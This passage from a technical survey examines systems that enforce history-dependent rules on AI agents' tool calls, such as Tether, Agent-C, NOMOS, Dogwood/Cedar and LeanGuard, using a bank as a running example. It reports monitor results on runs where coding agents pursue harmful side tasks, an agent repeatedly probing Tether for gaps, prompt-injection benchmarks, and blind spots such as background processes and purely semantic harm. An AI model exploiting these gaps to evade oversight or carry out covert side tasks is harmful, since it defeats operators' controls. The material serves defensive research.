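4. Tether translates these records into a few standard actions. If a process reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a copy. If the process reads a file and then sends data, Tether treats it as an upload.
5. The policy engine checks the actions. If it allows them, Tether sends the held requests and applies the file changes. Otherwise it discards them.

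The translation is deliberately cautious. System calls show that a process read one file and wrote another, but not whether any of the first file's contents went into the second, so Tether assumes they did. A search through every folder on the machine therefore counts as reading every file, including secret ones, even if the search finds nothing.

This method works only if Tether can undo the command. Changes to local files are easy to discard, but a bank can't make a real payment and then decide whether to allow it. For payments, the proxy does the same job as an ordinary enforcement point by holding the request.

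### Tether's results and their scope

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which coding agents do ordinary work, sometimes with a harmful side task. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor for Anthropic's Claude Code that uses a language model to judge commands. They also tested a version of Auto Mode that received Tether's policy as text.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs stopped | Harmless runs stopped |
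|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 100% of 199 | 2.3% of 218 |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode | 86.9% | 35.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode with the policy | 82.4% | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 100% of 145 | 5.0% of 1,372 |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode with the policy | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether stopped, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, and 7 involved undeclared websites. A human reviewer might have stopped some of these too. Tether stopped the other 17 because of commands that read sensitive files, such as searches of the whole machine.

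The 100% figures cover only "in-scope" runs, in which Tether could observe every action and had a model of what each action did. They exclude runs that had background processes continuing after a command ended, included database queries, or couldn't be replayed by the researchers. They also exclude harm that depends only on meaning, such as a malicious change to code the agent is allowed to edit. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs require a person or a language model to inspect the content.

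Tether could control many of the excluded runs by blocking all background processes and database connections. But that would also stop legitimate uses, and a coding agent that can't query a database is of limited use on many projects.

The low rate of false alarms also calls for some caution, because the researchers tested drafts of the policy on benchmark runs and revised the rules that blocked too much. They set each task's file labels and permitted websites from its description, without looking at the harmful side task. This is a reasonable way to write a policy, but the results don't show how many false alarms the same rules would cause on unfamiliar work.

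In a separate test, an agent could keep trying to get past Tether on ten small tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether as the researchers fixed gaps in the tracing. Tether's early failures show how much the labels depend on the translation step. If Tether misses a copy, the new file keeps its public label and the policy allows the upload.

Tether has no rules for rates or totals. Sistla and colleagues list action counts and rate limits as possible future additions.

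### Checks during generation and before deployment

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks the order of tool calls while the model generates them. A developer writes rules with predicates such as `Before` and `After`, and a logic solver tests whether a new call would break them. If it would, Agent-C makes the model produce another call. Open-weight models can restart from an earlier point in the text, but commercial models have to generate the whole call again.

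On a customer-service benchmark, Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100%, and its task completion rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. As with FORGE on the airline tasks, the agent did better when it could correct a forbidden call.

Agent-C's rules can also query the current data behind a tool. One rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card, and a function looks up the original method in the order record. The bank could use a similar function to check its ledger for the last hour's transfers. The limit would then depend on code in the function, which someone reading the rule wouldn't see.

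An `After` rule requires a later step, such as closing every file that the agent opens. If the agent tries to finish before completing that step, Agent-C ends the run with an error status.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent's workflow before anyone runs it. Some development tools, such as LangGraph and CrewAI, require developers to define the possible steps and the connections between them. Agentproof extracts these steps and connections, combines them with an automaton for each rule, and searches all reachable pairs of a workflow step and an automaton state for a violation. For the bank, it could find a path that reaches `transfer_funds` without human approval, even if no test had followed that path.

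Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows they had built themselves. They found structural faults such as dead ends in 27% of them, and 55% failed a rule requiring human approval. These figures show that the tool can find such faults, but they don't measure how common the faults are in real systems. The search took less than a second for workflows of up to 5,000 steps. The tool is much less useful for an agent that can call any tool at any time, because the map then contains nearly every possible order.

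### Which rules each approach can express

None of these systems replaces the bank's spending total. A sensible combination would enforce the $5,000 limit in the payment system, use a language with temporal operators for approvals and lookups, and add labels only where an agent can copy files or run shell commands. FORGE is more attractive when several agents exchange messages, because its graph can separate the agents that have handled credit data from those that haven't.

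In the table, "value matching" means comparing a field of the current call with a field of an earlier one, for example the account in a transfer with the account in a lookup. The rows for Rego and Dogwood assume a complete event log.

| Approach | Counts | Sums | Order | Value matching | Multi-step data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finite automaton | Small fixed counts | Impractical, or impossible without an upper bound | Yes | No | No |
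| Sapien | Possible in Python, within one task | Possible in Python, within one task | Yes | Yes | Only through steps that the policy names |
| FORGE | Yes, with manual timestamps for windows | With a summing function and manual timestamps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tether | No | No | Only through changes in labels or privileges | Only through labels on the same file or address | Yes |
| Agent-C | Possible through a function that reads tool data | Possible through a function that reads tool data | Yes | Yes | Only through steps that the rule names |
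| Dogwood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A fixed number of steps |
| Rego | Yes | Yes | By comparing timestamps | Yes | Only if other software supplies labels or dependencies |

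## Turning written policies into history-dependent rules

Even if a policy engine can count and add, someone still has to decide which events a written policy refers to. For example, "no more than three transfers per hour" could limit attempts or completed transfers, within any 60 minutes or each clock hour, per customer or per receiving account. These three choices, with two options each, give eight possible rules.

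Here are two of them applied to the same five transfers by one customer's agent. The payment system rejects the one at 10:35.

| Transfer | Attempts in any 60 minutes | Completed transfers in each clock hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | first, allow | first, allow |
| 10:35, fails | second, allow | second, allow, but the failure doesn't count |
| 10:50 | third, allow | second, allow |
| 10:55 | fourth, deny | third, allow |
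| 11:05 | at least the fourth, deny | first of the new hour, allow |

The two rules give different results at 10:55 because only one counts the failed attempt, and at 11:05 because only one has reset. Two transfers complete under the stricter rule and four under the other, and the bank's staff could defend either rule as the meaning of the sentence.

In Dogwood, each choice takes up only a few characters:

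```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer_funds",
    resource
)
when temporal {
    exists (n: Long).
        (count for (t: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 1h (              // any 60 minutes
                AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer_funds"::request {  // attempts
                    eventResource: resource,
                    input.toAccount: context.input.toAccount  // per receiving account
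                } && tp(t)
            ))) == n
        && n > 3                                     // the fourth is denied
};
```

Without the `toAccount` line, the rule counts all the transfers in the session. Counting completed transfers instead of attempts takes two edits. The rule has to count `::response` events, and because that count leaves out the current call, the last line has to become `n >= 3`. Otherwise, the rule wouldn't block a transfer until the fifth. The policy sentence clearly allows a third transfer and forbids a fourth, but a translator can still get the limit wrong.

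AWS advises policy authors to settle these points in the prose before anyone translates it. Ordinary conditions can be ambiguous too, and AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns against subjective terms such as "a reasonable amount" and sentences of the form "A or B and C". Suppose the bank allows a transfer if "the account is the customer's own or the recipient is known and the amount is under $1,000". A $4,000 transfer to the customer's own savings account is allowed if the $1,000 limit applies only to known recipients, but not if it applies to all transfers.

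Units cause a similar problem. AWS's translation of a $2,500 refund limit compares the tool's `amount` with 2500. If the tool takes amounts in cents, the rule enforces a limit of $25.

### Requirements that an engine can't enforce

Some sentences have no correct translation, however clearly the bank writes them. The examples below are close to ones AWS gives for Dogwood in AgentCore.

| Requirement | Can the engine enforce it? | What the bank can do |
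|---|---|---|
| Block a transfer if the total for the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000 | Yes, within a session | Write the rule |
| Refuse wire transfers at weekends and on US bank holidays | No, because Dogwood has no weekday function or holiday calendar | Supply the calendar or check it elsewhere |
| Allow ten transfers a day across all of a customer's simultaneous sessions | No, because the history covers one session | Keep a shared total outside the session |
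| Remove Social Security numbers from a dispute before storing it | No, because the engine can only allow or deny a call | Redact the text in another component |
| Act in the customer's best financial interest | No, because the sentence gives no condition to test | Use instructions, training and evaluations |

The holiday rule needs only a small amount of extra data. Rego has a weekday function, and the bank can load a list of holidays into OPA:

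```rego
local := [now, "America/New_York"]

closed if time.weekday(local) in {"Saturday", "Sunday"}

closed if time.date(local) in data.bank_holidays
```

The list would contain dates such as `[2026, 10, 12]`, and the `allow` rule would include `not closed`. If nobody adds the dates for 2027, the policy will treat every holiday that year as a working day, so it should also check that the list covers the current year.

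When a written rule requires changing a call, the engine can sometimes enforce a similar rule that blocks the call instead. The engine can't remove a Social Security number from a dispute, but it can refuse to file a dispute that contains one. The agent then has to rewrite the text and try again. AWS's version of this rule calls a content filter that returns a confidence score. The written rule gives no threshold, so the translation uses the filter's default of 0.2 rather than one the compliance team chose.

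The best-interest rule, by contrast, would not be testable even with more data. The bank could forbid transfers that overdraw an account, which would prevent one kind of harm, but an agent could obey that rule and still serve the customer badly.

### Errors in AWS's banking samples

AWS's private-bank walkthrough lists seven requirements from a compliance team and gives a policy for each, so readers can compare the prose with the code. AWS lists the post on its own site, with a summary that mentions capped financial exposure and human approval, but the code discussed here comes from the copy that HKU SPACE AI Hub published.

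One requirement caps trades at $60,000 per session. The sample is a `permit` for `execute_trade` that applies while a 24-hour total stays below 60,000, but the condition inside the sum selects price lookups:

```
AgentCore::Action::"get_market_price"::request {
    input.cost: amount,
    eventResource: resource
}
```

The walkthrough's test case has trades of $15,000, $22,000 and $30,000, and the rule should deny the third because it would bring the total to $67,000. If the agent checks the price of a $240 share before each trade and passes 240 as `cost`, the sum at the third trade is $720 and the rule permits the trade. The error can also block legitimate trades. After 250 such price checks the sum reaches $60,000, and the rule stops permitting trades even if the agent has bought nothing.

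The policy is well formed because Dogwood lets a rule about one tool add up numbers from another, which is sometimes useful. A check against the tool schema would catch the mistake only if `get_market_price` has no `cost` argument. The policy should sum `execute_trade` requests instead. A similar $60,000 cap on transfers in AWS's authoring guide does this correctly.

The rule that should stop trades after 15 minutes without the adviser, a `permit` with recent contact as its exception, gives these decisions:

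| Time since last contact | Does the exception apply? | Does the `permit` match? | Decision if no other `permit` matches | Intended decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | yes | no | deny | allow |
| 20 minutes | no | yes | allow | deny |

The policy is valid, since `permit ... unless` is an ordinary way to grant access with an exception. It may also look right to a reviewer, because the English rule is that the agent may not trade unless the adviser has been in touch, and the code is missing only the "not". Changing `permit` to `forbid` restores it. This is safer than changing `unless` to `when`, because the walkthrough's other `permit` rules could still allow a trade while the adviser was away if `when` were used.

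The remaining five samples also differ from the written requirements:

| Written requirement | What the sample does |
|---|---|
| Load the client's profile and then the portfolio before any trade | Requires these steps before `rebalance_portfolio`, but has no rule for `execute_trade` |
| Trade only in a portfolio that the profile lookup returned | Compares the profile numbers in the two requests and ignores the portfolio number |
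| Fetch the market price within one minute before a trade | Requires a price from the last 30 seconds, for any security |
| Get the adviser's approval for each trade above $25,000 | Reads the approval from an input to `approve_trade`, which the caller fills in |
| Don't buy a security and then sell it at a loss | Has an unmatched closing brace and names tools missing from the walkthrough's tool list |

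The portfolio error is probably the most serious of these, because the rule is meant to stop a prompt injection from redirecting a trade to another client's portfolio. If the lookup returned portfolio 8821, an agent can still trade in portfolio 3347 as long as it repeats the profile number from the lookup.

The price rule shows how tests can miss a mismatch. The walkthrough tests quotes that are four seconds and two minutes old, and both limits give the same results for those. A 45-second-old quote would have revealed the difference. The tests also don't include a quote for a different security.

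### AWS's authoring tool and what validation proves

AWS offers a tool, Policy Authoring, in which a language model translates a policy document into Dogwood. The model also receives a schema with the name, inputs and outputs of each tool, along with the available content filters and the identity claims that a policy may use. AWS describes four steps:

1. The tool splits compound sentences into separate rules.
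2. It sets aside any rule that the engine can't enforce.
3. It translates the remaining rules into Dogwood.
4. It runs Dogwood's own command-line checks on each policy. If a policy fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

The user gets the valid policies, each next to the sentence it came from, and a list of the rules the tool set aside.

Setting rules aside before translation matters because a model asked for a policy will usually produce one, even if it doesn't enforce the rule. Given the cap of ten transfers a day across simultaneous sessions, the model could write a valid policy that allows ten in each session. This policy would pass the checks, and the compliance team might believe that it limited each customer to ten transfers a day.

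Splitting a sentence into separate rules can allow actions that the original sentence forbids. One of AWS's examples allows refunds only between 9:00 and 17:00 UTC, and only up to $2,500. If each half became its own `permit`, meeting either condition would be enough, so a $10,000 refund would pass at noon. AWS's published translation avoids this by putting both conditions in one policy.

The same post translates "Do not initiate a transfer unless the caller's identity has been verified" as a `permit` conditioned on verification, so any plain `permit` for transfers would allow them without it. For the rule that refunds above $500 need a supervisor's approval, the post uses the safer form, a `forbid` with an exception for approved refunds.

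Validation proves that a policy follows Dogwood's grammar and that every name in it exists in the schema. In the private-bank samples, the grammar check would catch the unmatched brace. The name check would catch tools that don't exist, and the `cost` argument if the price tool doesn't have one. Neither can catch the inverted adviser rule, the 30-second window or the comparison of profile numbers. AWS leaves the document's owner to judge whether a policy matches its author's intent.

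The published translations also omit the required line `eventResource: resource`. AWS may have shortened the examples for the post, but anyone copying them will need to add the line.

Stateless policies can get a stronger check because AWS also uses automated reasoning to test safety conditions in the Cedar version of the tool. Cedar's analysis doesn't cover temporal conditions, so the rules that are hardest to read get the least automated checking. AWS's post gives no figures for how often the translations are wrong.

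### Translating a medical policy into Cedar

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a similar pipeline for Cedar and measures what the resulting rules block. Autoformalization means translating ordinary language into formal statements that software can check. Gemini 3 Pro writes candidate policies from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and a policy document. Cedar's tools then check the syntax and names, and look for policies that conflict or can never apply. A smaller model judges whether the policies match the original text. Gemini 3 Pro then tries again, using the criticism from both checks.

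The researchers used a synthetic policy of 88 rules for an agent that works with medical records. Hong and colleagues had written that policy for an earlier study and coded 23 of its rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the agent and counted how many their Cedar rules would have blocked:

| Tasks | Agent's tools | Runs judged unsafe under the 23 hand-coded rules | Runs blocked by the Cedar rules |
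|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw web requests | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Ordinary | Typed tools | 23.0% | 57.7% |
| Ordinary | Typed tools with hand-coded rules | 0.0% | 55.7% |
| Adversarial | Raw web requests | 78.0% | 72.0% |
| Adversarial | Typed tools | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Adversarial | Typed tools with hand-coded rules | 0.0% | 85.7% |

Mondl and colleagues attribute the higher block rates to wider coverage of the 88 rules. That may explain the rows with typed tools, but with raw web requests Cedar blocked fewer runs than the earlier study judged unsafe. One reason is that many runs only read records or made no tool calls, so the Cedar rules had few calls to deny.

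A high block rate doesn't show that the translations are correct either. Cedar blocked between 94% and 100% of the ordinary-task runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to get confirmation and to restate the patient's identity before each change. They fired 416 times each, so they may well have blocked the same calls. After a denial, a live agent might ask for confirmation and finish the task, or it might get stuck. Replays can't show which would happen, because the recorded agent never receives Cedar's denial.

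The result also reflects rules from two sources. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, transcribe constraints from the earlier study's server code. Of the 29 blocking rules in the published list of firings, 15 came from the policy document and 14 from that code.

Judging by their names, several of the rules depend on history, such as one that stops the agent after a tool error and another that requires an allergy check before a prescription. Mondl and colleagues list Cedar's lack of memory as a limitation and plan to add conditions on the order of actions.

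### NOMOS and defects in extracted rules

Yu and colleagues measured how often a language model's candidate rules were unusable. Their compiler, NOMOS, splits a policy into clauses. A model then turns each clause into a rule of the form "block this tool when this condition holds", choosing the condition from a fixed vocabulary that people wrote and coded in advance. The model does this five times, and NOMOS keeps only the rules that win a majority vote. Ordinary software checks the rules against the tool schema and saves each one with the policy sentence it came from.

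Some candidate rules would have made the agent useless. The model turned a clause requiring the agent to authenticate a customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. The bank would have the same problem if a rule blocked all tools until the agent had looked up an account, because the lookup would also be blocked. NOMOS repairs such a rule by exempting the tools that fulfill its condition.

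Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. This is what happened to the candidates:

| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired: the rule blocked a tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Repaired: the rule required confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| Corrected or rejected: the rule read an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
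| Rejected: no available tool could satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| Rejected: the rule covered all tools and couldn't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Rejected: too few votes | 3 | 1 |
| Merged with an identical rule | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced | 10 | 5 |

The model produced 79 airline candidates and 53 retail ones. Most of those removed were duplicates, as expected from running the same translation five times. The first five rows list the real defects, which affected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones.

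A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules required authentication in the airline setting, which has no authentication tool, so the rule would have blocked every call to the 14 tools. NOMOS detected this error while loading the rules.

With the compiled rules in force, the share of state-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tests and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tests. The agent also completed airline tasks more consistently over repeated trials. But the airline baseline depends on how one reads the confirmation clause. If one confirmation may cover a batch of changes, only 36.8% of the original calls were violations.

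Yu and colleagues also compared NOMOS with Progent, a system that, like Sapien, writes a new policy for each task. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 46.5% of cases without a defence, 5.6% with Progent and none with NOMOS. Most of Progent's failures came from requests such as paying a bill "like last month", which don't name the recipient's account. A policy based only on the request can't identify the right account, whereas the bank's standing policy can limit payments to known recipients. Without attacks, the agent completed 70.8% of tasks under NOMOS and 62.5% under Progent, but the difference could be due to chance because there were only 16 tasks.

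The fixed vocabulary makes these checks simple but returns part of the work to people. A limit on transfers per hour would need a condition for "the hourly limit is used up", and whoever coded that condition would have to choose the time window and decide whether failed transfers count. The model would only link the policy sentence to the condition.

Automatic repairs can also change a rule's meaning. In tests with the chat service Slack, one rule checked an argument that its tool didn't have, so it never blocked anything. NOMOS replaced the rule's condition with a broader one. Harmful calls then ran in none of the 105 attack cases, down from 15, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

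Other rules pass every structural check but still have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. NOMOS finds such errors by replaying its rules over recorded runs in which an agent without the rules completed its task. This rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs (96%), above the 90% at which NOMOS flags a rule for repair.

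The same method would probably expose AWS's inverted adviser rule, because that rule would block almost every trade made with an adviser present. The method would probably miss the fault in the $60,000 cap. Ordinary sessions rarely reach such a limit, so nearly every recorded trade would pass whether or not the cap added up the right numbers. To find the fault, a reviewer has to compare the tool named in the sum with the one in the written requirement.

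## Testing, proving and changing a rule set

Reading a rule rarely shows whether it gives the right decision for every possible history, so the bank also needs tests, and some properties are worth proving.

### Tests made of sequences and times

A stateless cap of $5,000 per transfer needs only a few tests, such as requests for $5,000 and $5,001 and one with no amount. For the limit in the running example, a test must also include earlier transfers and their times. Suppose each earlier transfer can be large or small, completed or failed, and inside or outside the window. That gives eight kinds of transfer and $8^3 = 512$ possible histories of three transfers, before the tester varies the new request.

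Most of these histories test the same thing, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A few tests near the points where the decision changes will catch most of the likely mistakes. These are for the Rego policy, including its checks on the history:

| Earlier transfers | Proposed transfer | Expected decision | Mistake that the test catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 at 10:00, $2,500 at 10:20 | $1,000 at 10:40 | allow | `<` instead of `<=` |
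| $1,500 at 10:00, $2,500 at 10:20 | $1,001 at 10:40 | deny | The sum omits the proposed transfer |
| $2,000 at 10:00, $2,000 at 10:20 | $2,000 at 10:40 | deny | Equal amounts merge |
| $2,000 at 10:00, $2,000 at 10:20 | $2,000 at 10:59:59 | deny | The window is too short |
| $2,000 at 10:00, $2,000 at 10:20 | $2,000 at 11:00:00 | allow | The window is too long |
| Empty list | $2,000 at 10:40 | allow | The rule blocks new customers |
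| No `history` field | $2,000 at 10:40 | deny | A missing history counts as zero |

OPA's test runner executes every rule whose name starts with `test_`. The third row looks like this:

```rego
package bank.limits_test

import data.bank.limits

test_equal_amounts if {
    not limits.allow with input as {
        "tool": "transfer_funds",
        "args": {"amount": 2000},
        "now": "2026-10-07T10:40:00Z",
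        "history_from": "2026-10-07T09:40:00Z",
        "history": [
            {"time": "2026-10-07T10:00:00Z", "tool": "transfer_funds", "amount": 2000},
            {"time": "2026-10-07T10:20:00Z", "tool": "transfer_funds", "amount": 2000}
        ]
    }
}
```

A test that expects a denial can pass for the wrong reason. If its author misspells `args`, the policy denies the request without comparing a total with the cap. Each such test should be paired with one that differs in a single detail and expects the opposite result, as in the first two rows.

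The tests need some adjustment for Dogwood. "Once within" still counts an event exactly 60 minutes old, so the fifth test should use 11:00:01. The Rego test sets its own clock, but AgentCore timestamps events itself, so testing a one-hour window on a real gateway takes an hour. The bank could test the same rule with a one-minute window first, then run one test with the full hour.

Tests of a rule about the order of events have to put the events in the order the rule covers. In the private-bank walkthrough republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, one policy covers buying a security and then selling it at a loss within 24 hours. The table of expected results for this policy lists sales followed by purchases, with a purchase expected to pass after seven minutes, so none of those cases would test the policy.

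### A deterministic rule can be the wrong rule

If one person writes both the rule and its tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. Someone who thinks the bank's limit resets every clock hour will write tests that pass only if it does.

Ravindran and Deochake (2026) warn in *ToolGuardian* that determinism does not guarantee correctness. ToolGuardian checks agents' tools with rules written in Answer Set Programming, a declarative logic language. Its rules gave the right answer in all 20 test scenarios, 12 of which were single calls and 8 multi-step workflows. The researchers designed the scenarios and rules together, so they treat the result as evidence that the code matches its specification, but not that the specification covers real use.

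They also tried a conventional program with the same policy and removed its checks on combinations of calls. Without those checks, the program still got all 12 single calls right, but only 4 of the 8 workflows. A test suite with only single calls would not have detected that every rule about combinations was missing.

For future policies, Ravindran and Deochake propose four kinds of check. For the bank, they could work as follows:

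- Rule-coverage tests record which rules the test suite triggers. If no test triggers the ban on outside email, nobody knows whether it works.
- Mutation tests introduce a deliberate mistake, for example changing `60m` to `30m`, and then run the suite. If every test still passes, the suite has a gap. The last column of the table above is in effect a list of mutations.
- Independently authored scenarios come from someone who has read the written policy but not the code, such as a member of the compliance team.
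- Safety invariants are statements that must hold for every history. The bank's could be that allowed transfers never add up to more than $5,000 in any 60 minutes.

The bank can test an invariant without a formal proof by generating thousands of random sequences of transfers. The test program sends each transfer to the rule, adds it to the history only if the rule allows it, and calculates the totals with separate code. This can find combinations nobody thought of, but it can't rule out a violation in a sequence it didn't generate.

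### Replaying logs and running in log-only mode

Recorded sessions give the bank realistic tests. It can run a proposed rule over last month's transfers and list the decisions that would change. It should first replay the current rule. If the results differ from the logged decisions, the log lacks something the rule used, such as the clock time or an earlier version of the history.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) replayed live runs of a policy runtime of the same name and reproduced all 7,720 decisions. They also replayed runs made without the guard, but could not check whether customers had consented in those runs, so their count of violations is a lower bound.

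Replays of cumulative limits have a further problem. A new rule may deny a transfer that really happened, and somebody has to decide whether later totals should still include it. Suppose the bank wants to lower its cap to $3,000 and replays three transfers that passed under the old one:

| Recorded transfer | Total with the recorded history | Total without transfers that the new rule denies |
|---|---|---|
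| $2,000 at 10:00 | $2,000, allow | $2,000, allow |
| $2,000 at 10:20 | $4,000, deny | $4,000, deny |
| $1,000 at 10:40 | $5,000, deny | $3,000, allow |

The last column is closer to what the live rule would do, but it is still only an estimate, because a live agent might react to the 10:20 denial.

Log-only mode evaluates a rule on live traffic without enforcing it. AgentCore can apply this mode to a whole policy engine, which then records whether it would allow each call, according to AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*. It can also apply it to a single policy, which then evaluates every request but neither blocks nor permits any, according to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*. On a live system, it is usually better to set only the new policy to log-only, because the old rules stay in force. HKU SPACE AI Hub advises against switching existing production policies to log-only, since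 they would stop protecting anything.

A cumulative limit in log-only mode probably reports too many denials, because the transfers it would have blocked still run and count toward later totals. A new `permit` is harder to test this way. If no other policy allows the call, AgentCore still denies it, so the log never shows what the agent would have done next had the call gone through.

The bank also has to confirm that the engine evaluated the rule. AgentCore's traces include a field that shows whether temporal evaluation ran, but AWS cautions that a run doesn't mean a temporal policy matched or determined the decision.

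### What Cedar's analysis can prove

A test covers one request, whereas automated analysis can cover all of them. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* (2025) presents an open-source toolkit that translates Cedar policies into mathematical formulas. It then passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To find out whether an edit grants anything new, the question for the solver is

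$$
\exists q:\ \text{New}(q) \land \lnot\,\text{Old}(q)
$$

where $q$ is a request and $\text{Old}$ and $\text{New}$ are the two versions of the policy set. Say the old version permits transfers of up to $5,000 and an edit also permits any transfer between a customer's own accounts. A $5,001 transfer to savings makes the formula true, so the edit does grant something new, and a reviewer can decide whether the bank wants that. If no request makes the formula true, the edit adds no permissions anywhere. AWS lists related questions that the toolkit can answer, such as whether two policies are equivalent, whether a change breaks existing access, and whether a new policy could accidentally deny everything.

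With a temporal condition, the solver would have to consider every possible history as well as every request. A history can have any number of events, and a decision can depend on a sum over them. According to InfoQ, Cedar's analysis relies on identical requests getting identical answers, and AWS says it created a separate language because extending Cedar would have meant losing that analysis.

A possible workaround is to analyse the Cedar that Dogwood produces, in which each temporal condition is a true-or-false field. But the solver would have no information about which values can occur. In the faulty cool-down that matches its own request, the field is true for every transfer, so no transfer passes. An analysis that also allowed the field to be false would wrongly show that some transfers pass.

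The bank can keep part of the guarantee by writing all its temporal rules as `forbid` policies and its ordinary permissions in plain Cedar, because a `forbid` can only remove permissions. If the analysis proves that the plain policies never allow a junior employee's agent to close an account, adding temporal `forbid` rules can't change that, but a temporal `permit` could. A proof that an action is possible may not hold once temporal rules are added, because they might block the action every time.

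### LeanGuard's rules and proofs

LeanGuard's policies are programs in Lean 4, a language for writing both software and mathematical proofs. A small trusted program, called the kernel, checks each proof. A policy author writes predicates, which are ordinary functions that test, for example, whether an order belongs to the customer. Policies can also refer to earlier events through three temporal operators. `PREVIOUS` refers to the last relevant event, `ONCE` refers to any earlier event, and `SINCE` works like Dogwood's operator of the same name. Each operator can have a time window and can be limited to events with the same principal, conversation or resource.

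LeanGuard has a third kind of rule in addition to permits and forbids. A requirement must hold whenever it applies, whatever the permits allow:

$$
\text{allow} \iff
\text{some permit holds} \land \text{every requirement holds} \land \text{no forbid holds} \land \text{no error occurs}
$$

If the bank made the account lookup a requirement, a colleague couldn't cancel it by adding a plain permit, as can happen in Dogwood. The last term handles missing data. If the account's status is missing, a rule such as "the account is not frozen" causes an error rather than coming out true, and LeanGuard denies the call.

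Sankar and colleagues prove that the program that evaluates the rules agrees with a separate mathematical definition of them, for every policy and for histories of any length. They read the history from the newest event to the oldest, so "once in the past" becomes "eventually" in a standard logic for sequences that is already defined in Lean. Lean checks the proofs when the developer builds the policy, and a script rejects any theorem with an unproved gap.

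No new proof is necessary when the agent proposes a call. LeanGuard does the following each time:

1. It takes a snapshot of the relevant data from the backend and checks the call's arguments.
2. It evaluates the compiled rules on the call, the snapshot and the recorded history.
3. If they allow the call, it saves a reservation before the tool runs.
4. It records whether the call succeeded, failed or has an unknown outcome. In the last case the reservation stays in place.

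The main proof is about the evaluator, so it wouldn't reveal that somebody had typed 30 minutes instead of 60. A developer can also prove statements about a particular policy. One published theorem establishes that every call a certain template allows has a valid grant for each of its effects and, where necessary, an unused confirmation. The bank could try to prove its $5,000 invariant the same way, which would cover all histories, not only randomly generated ones. Someone would have to state the theorem correctly and prove it, whereas Cedar's toolkit answers its standard questions automatically.

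### LeanGuard's results

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and on DTap, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. When a call was denied, the agent received either a bare denial, which showed only that the call hadn't run, or feedback that also included the broken rule and a hint.

| Measure | No guard | Bare denial | Feedback |
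|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| τ²-bench runs with a violation, according to a model acting as judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Successful direct attacks on DTap | 57.9% | not tested | 5.9% |
| Successful indirect attacks on DTap | 22.3% | not tested | 3.8% |
| Legitimate DTap tasks completed | 53.1% | not tested | 12.5% |

In the 1,390 unguarded τ²-bench runs, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, and 17 of these broke a temporal rule. LeanGuard let none through. Its runtime is designed to execute only calls that its policy allows, so the effect on task completion is more informative. The drop with feedback was small enough to be due to chance, but completion of retail tasks fell more, from 73.9% to 66.0%.

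The DTap figures overstate the protection LeanGuard would give in a normal deployment. The agents had permission to read data but not to change it, so LeanGuard blocked legitimate bookings and trades along with the attacks. Telecom is a fairer comparison because its legitimate tasks rarely needed to change data. Its completion rate stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

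The τ²-bench policies have 45 rules for 43 tools. A language model drafted the rules from the written policies, and people corrected them by hand. Two of the finished rules were stricter than the written policies, and those two alone stopped 164 calls. The researchers also found that the rules lacked a cumulative limit on mobile-data top-ups. Every proof passed despite these differences, because the proofs don't refer to the written policies.

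### Dead ends between rules

Two rules can each be correct alone and still block an action permanently together. Suppose the bank's compliance team wants a fraud check before anyone asks the customer to approve a large transfer. The fraud team pays for each check, so it wants the customer's approval first:

```
// From the compliance team
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___approve_transfer",
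    resource
)
unless temporal {
    formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"Bank___run_fraud_check"::response {
        eventResource: resource
    }
};

// From the fraud team
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___run_fraud_check",
    resource
)
unless temporal {
    formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"Bank___approve_transfer"::response {
        eventResource: resource
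    }
};
```

In a new session, neither tool has a response event, and the agent can't create one because a denied call leaves only an error event. Both policies are valid Dogwood, and a test of either one would pass if it used a suitable invented history.

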